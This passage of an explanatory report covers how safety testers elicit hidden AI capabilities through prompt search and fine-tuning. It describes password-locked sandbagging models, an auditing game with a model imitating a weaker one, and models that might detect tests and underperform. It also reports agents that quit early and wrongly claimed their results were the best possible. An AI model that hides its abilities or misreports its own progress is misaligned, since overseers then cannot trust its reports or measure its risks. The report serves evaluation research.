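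They divided the agent's performance into efficiency, which is how much the agent improves per label, and propensity, which is how much of its label budget it uses before stopping. An agent with 10,000 labels can fail by learning little from each one, or by learning quickly but stopping after 3,000.

Extra instructions raised the agent's scores without requiring more labels. The researchers told the agent that it could learn the judge's preferences from the feedback and that a near-perfect prompt existed, and gave it general advice, such as running controlled comparisons. With GPT-5.5 as the agent and a budget of 1,000 labels, the statements about what was achievable alone raised the normalized score from 0.133 to 0.412.

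Getting the agent to use more of its budget was harder. When the researchers blocked the final submission until the agent had used 95% of its labels, it wasted many of them rescoring old prompts in large batches. When they told it to keep working after each submission, it eventually claimed in 13 of 15 runs that it had reached a plateau or run out of ideas, with more than half its labels left on average. Two other changes to the scaffold (the program that runs the agent) worked better. One replaced the agent after every submission with a fresh copy that received its predecessor's notes and files, and the other regularly condensed the agent's history. The fresh copies and the extra instructions together roughly doubled the score at every budget.

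The two parts are not fully separate. With 1,000 labels, the agent already used nearly all of its budget, but fresh copies still raised the score. They also used about 2.4 times as many tokens, so they made better use of the labels partly by thinking more about each one.

In one of the runs where the agent gave up, it said a prompt scoring 4.1 was the best it could find, although the researchers' instructions put the achievable score at around 9. Anyone who relied on the agent's claim would have set the upper bound far too low. The researchers could tell the agent that a high score was possible because they already knew this, but a tester looking for an unknown ability usually doesn't know what score is possible. The sentences about the achievable score didn't describe what the judge scored highly, so the agent still had to work that out.

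### Models trained to hide an ability

To find out how often elicitation misses an ability, researchers need models whose abilities they already know. They can train a model to do well only when the prompt contains a password. Anyone with the password can then check what the model can do, and others can try to recover the ability without it. Researchers call this deliberate underperformance sandbagging.

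Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) tested several techniques this way in *The Elicitation Game*. They used ordinary password-locked models and harder ones made by circuit-breaking, which trains both the model's internal activity and its output to change when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both types. Successful techniques included showing the model solved examples and writing the first words of its answer, and combinations worked better. On programming tasks, prompting failed with the circuit-broken models, and only fine-tuning recovered the ability.

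One likely reason for the difference is that a multiple-choice answer needs a single correct letter, while a program needs hundreds of correct tokens in a row. The researchers wrote their prompts by hand, so an automatic search might have done better. But if every candidate prompt leaves the model locked, they all get about the same low score, and the search can't use the scores to find which prompts are closer to working.

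Later studies complicate the advice to rely on fine-tuning. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compares prompting with training on a small number of correct examples, using the same Mistral models as *The Elicitation Game*. One method trains only a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The table gives multiple-choice accuracy in percent, and "instruct" marks the versions trained to follow instructions.

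| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First words of the answer supplied | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on (LoRA) | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Training a few attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

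Prompting beat ordinary fine-tuning on both password-locked models, by up to 34 points. On the circuit-broken instruct model, both prompting methods scored close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and training did better. A tester who prompted only with solved examples would have concluded that the circuit-broken base model had almost none of the tested knowledge, but it scored 60.8% when given the first words of its answer.

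The same technique can also have opposite effects on different models. When Niyigaba and colleagues instructed unmodified models to underperform on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, five solved examples raised Qwen3-32B's score from 27% to 73% and lowered Mistral-24B's from 24% to 16%. Fine-tuning brought both scores to between 63% and 69%.

Testers with access to a model's internals can also try to recover hidden capabilities by editing its internal activity. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, recorded a model's activity when it answered honestly and when it underperformed. They found the direction in which the two differed, then set the activity along that direction to its honest value while the model answered new questions. Across eleven password-locked models, this recovered 94% to 101% of the lost accuracy,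 about as much as fine-tuning, without changing any weights. The method failed on circuit-broken models, and it needs a sample of honest behaviour to copy, which for the password-locked models came from using the password.

Le and colleagues describe tests that change only a model's input as giving a lower bound on its capability, and methods that alter its weights or activity as giving estimates closer to an upper bound. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, since such methods can often do more than a prompt. But a successful edit still shows only that the model can do at least that well, and the Mistral results show that ordinary fine-tuning can score below a simple prompt.

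### An adversarial test

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless they received a secret trigger. A blue team had to identify those two. One of them, Cedar, was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate the answers of an 8-billion-parameter one, so its mistakes looked like a weaker model's genuine mistakes.

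The blue team relied heavily on prompting, with solved examples and sixteen other system prompts. Cedar gained less from this than some of the honest models did. At the end of the first phase, the team classified only one of the five models correctly and named Cedar as the only one fit to deploy. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration worked much better, raising Cedar above the level it reached with its password. In a later analysis, it also restored the other hidden ability. The best setting varied, so the team picked whichever stage of training scored highest on the evaluation, which means some of the measured gain may be luck.

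Fine-tuning can also raise a model's score by more than the model was hiding. The second underperforming model, Oak, gained 13 points on a set of computer security challenges when given its trigger, but about 35 points after training on one demonstration. At least some of the extra 22 points must have come from something other than removing the lock. Honest models sometimes improved too, by as much as 10 points on graduate-level science questions, so a large gain doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything.

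These experiments suggest that a method's success on short answers is weak evidence that it will work on longer tasks, and that no method works best on every model. Testers should therefore try several different kinds of method and take the best one's score on tasks that weren't used to choose it. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms for reasons of its own. A method that unlocks them could therefore still fail on a real case, although failure on them does reveal a weakness in the method.

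### Did the ability come from the model or the prompt?

A prompt can supply much of the procedure for solving a task. *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves an extreme case by constructing a single fixed Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, that can compute any computable function given the right prompt. The prompt contains a program written in a few simple instructions, such as "move left", "write 1" and "if this cell is 0, jump to step 12". The network carries out the program one instruction at a time and writes down each step.

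By the definition of A*, this network can do anything a computer can do. But it contains no knowledge of chess or chemistry, and whoever wrote the prompt had to know how to solve the problem. The network is a special construction, and trained models follow long programs far less reliably. Still, the theorem shows why "some prompt makes the model succeed" can be a weak claim about the model.

Real prompts fall somewhere between a reminder and a full solution:

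| What the prompt adds | Example | What a higher score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Put the final number last | The model could do the task, but the scoring program missed its answers |
| General method | Work step by step and check the result | The model can carry out a method it didn't choose by default |
| Facts | In this medical code, "0Z" means that no device was used | The model can apply a fact that it may not have known |
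| Answers | The winning moves against a fixed opponent | The model can copy |

The auditing game included an example of the last type, using fine-tuning rather than a prompt. After training on one demonstration of tic-tac-toe, most of the models' scores rose to nearly 100%. Their opponent always replied the same way, so repeating the demonstrated moves was enough to win.

Xu, Zhang and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Elicitation*, distinguish between eliciting what a model knows and providing what it doesn't, and they designed a search to provide the missing knowledge. The proposer, DeepSeek-V3, looks at the task model's errors, works out which facts were missing and adds them to the prompt under topic headings. The task models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, both from 2024 and much weaker than the proposer. The default prompt combined a standard task instruction with "You are a helpful assistant".

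Over 15 benchmarks in medicine, law and finance, the average score rose from 60.1% to 67.6% for Llama and from 57.5% to 64.9% for Qwen. Earlier search methods with the same proposer changed Llama's average by between −0.8 and +1.4 points. The largest gain was on MedConceptsQA, a test of medical codes, where Llama went from 28.3% to 51.7%. Every published score on that benchmark is a multiple of 1/60, which is consistent with a test of 60 questions. Llama would then have answered 14 more questions correctly, which is probably more than luck but too few to measure the size of the gain well.

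The difference comes from what the prompts contained. Those for Llama had an average of 57 pieces of subject knowledge, compared with about 8 in PromptAgent's prompts and 2 in OPRO's. Giving Llama web search results instead raised its MedConceptsQA score to 46.7%, which also suggests that it lacked the facts. A reader who saw only the rise to 51.7% could easily conclude that an 8-billion-weight model already knew the codes.

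The two kinds of search are less distinct than Xu and colleagues make them seem. On the same medical codes, PromptAgent raised Qwen from 35.0% to 50.0% when it had as many rounds as their method, which reached 53.3%, a difference of two questions. PromptAgent also shows mistakes to a stronger model and asks it for a better prompt, and the stronger model can add facts when it writes one.

Methods that write a new prompt for every question also risk giving away part of the answer in the prompt. In *Knowing How to Edit*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge such prompts, based partly on how likely each prompt makes the correct answer. A prompt that hints at the answer would score well on that measure. A strong model writing the prompts could also solve the question itself and pass on most of the solution as advice.

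### How to check for supplied content

A score alone doesn't show whether a model already had an ability, because a hidden ability and a missing one can look the same before elicitation, as Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) note in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. They propose measuring how much usable information a model gains from fine-tuning. Before the model trains on each example, the researcher records its loss on the right answer, in bits. The researcher then subtracts the model's average loss on new examples after training from each recorded loss and adds up the differences. If the recorded losses are 2.0, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 bits and the average loss after training is 0.1, the total is 1.9 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0 = 2.4 bits. Bringing out an ability the model already has should take little information, and teaching it a new one should take more.

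The same reasoning applies loosely to prompts. "Let's think step by step" contains no information about any particular problem, so the arithmetic it brings out must come from the model. A prompt with 57 medical facts could have supplied much of the knowledge in the model's answers.

Using the task model as its own proposer removes the most obvious outside source of knowledge. DeBoP and the main GEPA tests did this, and PromptAgent kept most of its gain when the task model replaced GPT-4 as the proposer. Feedback can still add outside knowledge, because any proposer that is given correct answers or a list of missing documents can copy them into the prompt.

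A tester can quickly read the winning prompt and delete passages from it to see how much they matter, as Lumer and colleagues did when they removed the copied answers from their research agent's prompts. A tester can also ask the task model about each fact without the searched prompt. If the model can already explain what "0Z" means, the prompt only helped it recall the meaning.

*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, suggests a more systematic test. It measures a model on a task with no help, with correct answers to the steps that the task depends on, and with wrong answers to those steps. To apply this test to a searched prompt, a tester could add only the prompt's facts to the default prompt. Suppose the default prompt scores 40%, the default prompt with the facts scores 58%, and the full searched prompt scores 60%. The facts then account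 for 18 of the 20 points. If adding false facts instead lowers the score well below 40%, the model is probably relying on the prompt more than on its own knowledge.

Another check is to test the prompt on tasks where its content doesn't help. For example, one could try a prompt full of facts about one group of medical codes on a different group. If the gain disappears, it probably came from those facts, and if much of it remains, the prompt also taught a method or fixed the format. The new tasks should be about as hard as the old ones under the default prompt, or the comparison won't mean much.

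How much it matters that a prompt supplies facts depends on the purpose of the test. A company that wants accurate medical coding can use the supplied facts whatever their source. In a safety evaluation, it also matters whether people who might misuse the model could supply the same facts. If the facts are in any textbook, the score with them is a fair estimate of what those people could achieve with the model. If an expert had to write them, most of the danger may come from the expert rather than the model.

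### Bounding people and bounding the model

A safety evaluation needs an upper bound, and Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two kinds. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most that people could get out of a model by prompting it, giving it tools or fine-tuning it. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates the worst that the model itself might do if something it encounters in use triggers dangerous behaviour that didn't appear in tests.

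For the first, a red team stands in for the people of concern. The team has to do at least as well as those people would, but it doesn't have to find the best possible prompt. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists they represent. Prompt search suits this task because it supplements the team's labour and can score thousands of prompts that nobody would try by hand. If outsiders can only send the model text, a thorough search covers much of what they could do, though they may also give the model tools or let it make many attempts.

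If outsiders can download or fine-tune the model, the red team has to try fine-tuning as well as prompt search. Better methods can also make an old result obsolete. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can then repeat the test and restrict access if necessary. It can't withdraw published weights, so before release the red team would have to anticipate any better methods that others might develop later.

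The second bound is much harder to establish with prompt search. Redwood Research argues that prompting can be enough if the developer first trains a version of the model to be helpful with every request, including dangerous ones. Such training should remove a general reluctance to help with harmful tasks, because that reluctance would also show up during training. Prompt search can then fix some of the remaining ordinary problems, such as a misread format. The argument fails if the model underperforms only on the few tests that matter, because training would rarely affect that behaviour. A model that recognizes a test could do badly with every candidate prompt, and its scores would then stay low throughout the search.

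Cedar's trigger was a string of reserved tokens that people never type, so a proposer that rewrites instructions in plain English would be very unlikely to find it. Prompt search can disprove a safety claim of this second kind by finding an input that unlocks dangerous behaviour. It can't establish such a claim, because the developer learns little about other inputs from a search that finds nothing.

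Redwood Research judged the models of its time incapable of such targeted underperformance, which would make prompting sufficient. That judgement may no longer hold, because by December 2025 Taylor and colleagues cited evidence that leading models had many of the necessary skills, such as noticing that they were being tested and imitating weaker systems.

Where developers can't rule this behaviour out, Redwood Research recommends fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task itself. But a model may do a task better in its own way than by imitating human demonstrations, and it may underperform only on tasks that the training set leaves out. Developers can test the procedure on password-locked models, but only with abilities they already know how to bring out.

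## How much prompt search should a safety evaluation do?

A developer or regulator often has to judge from a few dozen test tasks whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. If testers do too little prompt search, they can miss an ability. If they report the best prompt's score on the same tasks they used to choose it, they can credit the model with an ability it lacks. Nobody has established the right amount of search, but the choice can be guided partly by the consequences of each error and the resources of likely attackers.

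The judgement affects how a company secures a model and who can use it. OpenAI (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as its first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous abilities. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), a model at that level, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in several well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person directing each step. OpenAI responded with stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, and more monitoring. It also planned to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers at first.

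OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classifies three models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but places all three below the High threshold for AI self-improvement. Findings that a model falls below a threshold depend most on elicitation, because a model that fails a test may pass with a better prompt.

### The cost of each error

Let P be the probability that the model is over the threshold. Going without safeguards has an expected cost of P × C(miss), where C(miss) is the cost of releasing a dangerous model unprotected. Adding safeguards has an expected cost of (1 − P) × C(false alarm). Safeguards are therefore worth adding when

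P > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should add safeguards whenever P is above 1/11, or about 9%. If it is a hundred times as bad, the cutoff is about 1%.

Even when missing a dangerous capability would do much more harm than a false alarm, an inflated selection score is a poor safety margin, because the size of the inflation depends on the number of prompts and tasks in the search, not on how dangerous a miss would be. A tester who wants a margin can instead use the held-out score and set the alarm a stated distance below the danger threshold. False alarms also do harm, since limits on a strong cyber model keep out people who would use it for defence.

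An inflated score can even lead a developer to underestimate a new model's risk, if the score belongs to the model used for comparison. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" if, among other conditions, it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks than a reference model whose risks the developer has already found acceptable. The developer can then skip independent external evaluation. Suppose the reference model's true accuracy is 60%, but the developer recorded its selection score of 68%. A new model with a true accuracy of 66% would then be judged no more capable. The Code requires a safety margin for measurement error, but a margin based on an ordinary confidence interval doesn't allow for the winner's curse.

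Recent system cards also use comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 supports its risk assessment partly by noting that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. A later Anthropic card compares Claude Mythos 5.1's cyber scores with those of earlier models.

| Use of the score | If the score is too low | If the score is too high |
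|---|---|---|
| Deciding on safeguards | The developer may release a dangerous model unprotected | The developer may restrict a harmless model |
| Trend over several models | Better prompting later looks like a new ability | The next model may seem not to have improved |
| Comparison with a reference model | A low score for the new model makes it look safer | A high score for the reference model makes the new one look safer |

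An error of the same size in every score cancels out in a trend or a comparison. But searching harder for some models than for others can distort both. Giving every model the same search procedure and budget reduces this problem, and reporting scores from both the default prompt and the prompt found by search helps readers spot it.

Another policy is to use the same prompt for every model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, recommends scoring all models' answers in the same way. It allows different prompts when the aim is to find out what each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may work badly with another.

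### Matching the attacker's effort

Most guidance bases the amount of elicitation on the people who might misuse the model. Shah and colleagues considered having testers put in more effort, weighted by quality, than an attacker probably would. They thought this was probably too conservative and a poor use of effort, and they left the right amount as an open question.

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to add unacceptable cyber risk. They divide the argument into claims, attach evidence to each, and list ways it could fail, including "prosaic underelicitation", where the testers didn't try hard enough to bring out the model's capabilities. Limited elicitation may be enough for risks from unskilled attackers, but for skilled attackers the testers may need the best available prompts, tools,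 agent programs and fine-tuning. Even then, a government might have better private training data than the testers, so Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the thresholds conservatively.

Developers who sign the EU Code commit to "at least state-of-the-art" elicitation. They have to match both the elicitation abilities of the relevant misusers and the tools and agent programs the model will have in ordinary use. The listed techniques include prompt engineering, fine-tuning and more computation at test time.

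The Code gives few numbers for this work. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and it requires adequate computation and staff without specifying amounts. By contrast, for the security of a company's systems, it defines an outside attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Following the Code is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the Commission was due to start enforcing the Act's rules for general-purpose models in August 2026.

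If testers have to match a motivated attacker, they should usually include an automated prompt search, because it is cheap. Agrawal and colleagues spent $86 on all their GEPA searches with GPT-4.1 Mini. Searches on long agent tasks with a leading model would cost far more, but still little compared with a budget of €1 million.

Attackers also need a way to score candidate prompts. AISI notes that attackers differ in computing resources, technical skill, and the expertise they need to write prompts and judge answers. A hacker can run an exploit to see whether it works, but someone planning a biological attack has no comparably quick test. A search that uses an expert-written scoring program may therefore give the model more help than that person could. Such a search could still be worth running, because one skilled person can share a good prompt with many unskilled people.

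Prompt search shouldn't use the whole budget, because other parts of the setup also affect the score. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how small losses can compound. If nine parts of a setup each let the model reach 95% of its potential, and their effects are independent, the model reaches 0.95⁹, or 63%, of its potential overall. At 90% each, it reaches 39%. They caution that real settings interact and can compensate for one another. Still, a model without a necessary tool will probably gain more from getting it than from another hundred prompts.

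Deciding when to stop is harder. Goemans and colleagues recommend revising prompts, fine-tuning and agent programs until no easily fixed failures remain and further work brings diminishing returns. The agents that gave up on the poetry task showed that a plateau alone is weak evidence that a model can't do better, so testers should also try different methods or ask a separate team to improve on the result.

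### Which failures should testers fix?

METR (formerly ARC Evals), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, published example guidelines in 2024 that sort failures by how easily someone could fix them. Testers work on a development suite of tasks, then measure the result on a separate test suite. They sort the failures into three types:

| Type of failure | Example | What testers do about it |
|---|---|---|
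| Spurious | The model refuses, or the program cuts off the instructions | Fix it, even if it first appears on the test suite |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Try to fix it on the development suite, but leave it on the test suite |
| Trade-off | The model checks every step and runs out of tokens | Either treat it as spurious, or fix it on the development suite only |

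Prompt search mostly fixes spurious failures and trade-offs, judging by the results in earlier sections. DeepSeek gained on MATH-500, for example, because it avoided formatting errors, which METR counts as spurious failures, and no longer ran out of tokens, which is METR's example of a trade-off.

Failures caused by missing knowledge are harder to classify. METR counts a failure as spurious if the model lacks only a few generally useful facts, such as the current date, that testers could put in the prompt for every task. A failure caused by a lack of expertise in the subject is real. The 57 medical facts in a prompt found by search fall somewhere between these two cases.

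When a model fails a task in the test suite for a spurious reason, testers can fix the problem and rerun the task, or count the attempt as a success. This suits a safety decision, where missing a dangerous capability is worse than a false alarm, but it lets the testers' judgement raise the score. A report should therefore give the score before and after these corrections, especially if anyone will use the score to compare models.

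METR also guards against judgement calls that lower the score. A company usually wants its model to score low on a test of dangerous capabilities, although it wants high scores for advertising. If excluding or repeating runs makes the score much lower, METR treats that as evidence that someone is gaming the evaluation.

A much higher score on the development suite than on new tasks is another warning sign, because the testers may have overfitted their setup to the suite. Some gap is normal, since the winner's curse produces one even without overfitting. METR recommends also testing a less tuned version, to see whether the extra tuning has lowered performance on new tasks. After a prompt search, the default prompt can serve as that version.

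As a last step, the testers state that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. METR suggests checking this claim later by having another team try to improve the score. METR had not yet run a full evaluation under these rules when it wrote them, and it described them as informed guesses.

Later guidance also separates the tasks used for tuning from those used for the final result. AISI's checklist includes choosing a baseline, running a pilot study, preventing leaks between training and test data, and trying all the prompting techniques that could help. Its researchers also report negative results so that colleagues don't repeat failed attempts. The International Network explicitly allows testers to use a language model to optimize prompts, but it counts tuning on the tasks used for the final result among "the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation.

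The Network suggests using a few tasks for exploration by hand, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. These shares are a rule of thumb, and the Network notes that the number of tasks matters more than the percentage. Its advice covers automated question-and-answer tests and leaves most details of agent tests to other guides. It builds on a US draft on benchmark testing, described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). Both the advice and the draft are voluntary.

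### What developers report

Public documents show a lot of elicitation by some companies, but little sign of automated prompt search. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers had reported by November 2025. For five of them (Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud), the entry is "Not Mentioned". The other three reported the following:

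| Developer and model | Prompting | Other elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Revised prompts after analysing failures in tests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Tools, extended reasoning, several attempts, versions trained not to refuse |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Used prompting "where relevant", without specifying which tests | Tools, up to 12 attempts in cyber tests, special training |
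| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Used prompt engineering in weapons and cyber tests | Tools, agent programs, 10 to 50 attempts in cyber tests |

None of these entries lists an automated prompt search. Anthropic revised prompts after failures, much as GEPA's proposer does, but the table doesn't show how many versions the company tried or whether it scored the last one on new tasks.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety framework, which includes "leveraging prompt optimization" among its elicitation methods. This could mean optimizing prompts by hand, and a framework describes what a company plans to do, not what it did in a particular test. The review scores this part of the framework at 75% and recommends more detail on the resources that attackers might have. Developers may run searches that they don't report, so we can't tell from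 public documents how common the practice is.

### An example with 40 tasks

Suppose experts have written 40 tasks, and the developer has set the danger threshold at solving 50% of tasks of this kind. A search will compare 16 prompts. Their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and any two prompts give different results on 20% of tasks. How many of the 40 tasks should the search use?

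The table gives four options. The real lead is how much better the chosen prompt is than the average candidate, calculated with the formula in the section on the winner's curse. The standard error assumes an accuracy near 50%. The fifth column gives the highest held-out score that would count as evidence that a model is below the threshold, because a model with a true accuracy of 50% would score that low less than 5% of the time. The last column gives the chance that a model with a true accuracy of 30% would score that low.

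| Search tasks | Held-out tasks | Real lead (points) | Standard error (points) | Result needed to show "below 50%" | Chance for a 30% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 4.0 | 9.1 | 10 of 30 or fewer | 73% |
| 20 | 20 | 5.1 | 11.2 | 5 of 20 or fewer | 42% |
| 28 | 12 | 5.7 | 14.4 | 2 of 12 or fewer | 25% |
| 32 | 8 | 5.9 | 17.7 | 1 of 8 or fewer | 26% |

The last two rows follow the International Network's rule of thumb. Searching on 32 tasks instead of 10 finds a prompt about 2 points better but nearly doubles the standard error. Only about a quarter of models well below the threshold could then be shown to be below it. With so few tasks, it is better to search on about 10 and keep 30 for the measurement.

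With a larger search set, the proposer also sees more kinds of failure, an advantage the calculation leaves out. Testers can often get this advantage from public tasks on the same subject. If they run the whole search on those tasks, all 40 of their own remain for the measurement, and the chance in the last column rises to about 80%. But the prompt may then suit the public tasks better than the experts' tasks.

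Suppose the testers search on 10 tasks and hold out 30. The winning prompt solves 7 of the 10 search tasks (70%) and 14 of the 30 held-out tasks (47%), and the default prompt solves 11 of the same 30. Reporting the search score would put the model well over the threshold. That score is 23 points higher than the held-out score, and the winner's curse alone would explain about 16 of those points.

The 95% interval around 47% runs from 30% to 64%, so the test doesn't show whether the model is above or below the 50% threshold. More tasks would narrow the interval, but if the true accuracy is 47%, the test would need roughly 1,400 tasks to have an 80% chance of showing that the accuracy is below 50%.

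The developer can still make a decision. If every true accuracy was equally likely before the test, 14 successes out of 30 leave a 36% chance that the model is over the threshold with this prompt. That is far above the 9% cutoff that applies when a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, so the developer should add the safeguards. With 11 successes the chance would be 7.5%, just under the cutoff. Even that margin would be too small, because the calculation covers only one prompt and a better one may exist.

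### What a report should disclose

Readers can't check a conclusion like this without knowing how the testers got the score, and academic papers often leave out even basic settings. In an audit that first appeared in May 2026, Gringras and Salahshoor identified 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning. Of the abstracts about reasoning models, 2.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on, compared with 21.2% of full texts (111 of 524). Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of the test.

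A smaller audit by Ko and colleagues of 159 medical papers in leading journals found that 49.1% included the exact prompt and 6.3% included information about web access. These figures describe academic research in general, and reports on dangerous capabilities may be more or less complete.

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for describing the model and its settings. After a prompt search, readers also need to know how the testers arrived at the final prompt. The number of candidates and search tasks indicates how much luck to expect in the selection score. The proposer's identity shows whether a stronger model could have supplied knowledge, and the budget lets a regulator compare the search with what an attacker could afford. For the 40-task example, the disclosure could look like this:

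| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Default score | 11 of 30 held-out tasks (37%) with a one-line instruction; 95% interval 22% to 54% |
| Searched score | 14 of the same 30 tasks (47%); 95% interval 30% to 64% |
| Gain | 5 tasks gained and 2 lost, or +10 points; 95% interval −7 to +27 |
| Search budget | 160 runs of the task model on 10 other tasks |
| Proposer | The task model, with the graders' comments on its failures |
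| Candidates | 16, in a single round |

The winning prompt may be too dangerous to publish if it helps a model carry out attacks. Under the EU Code, a developer can instead show that its results are reproducible by giving its elicitation techniques securely to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models.
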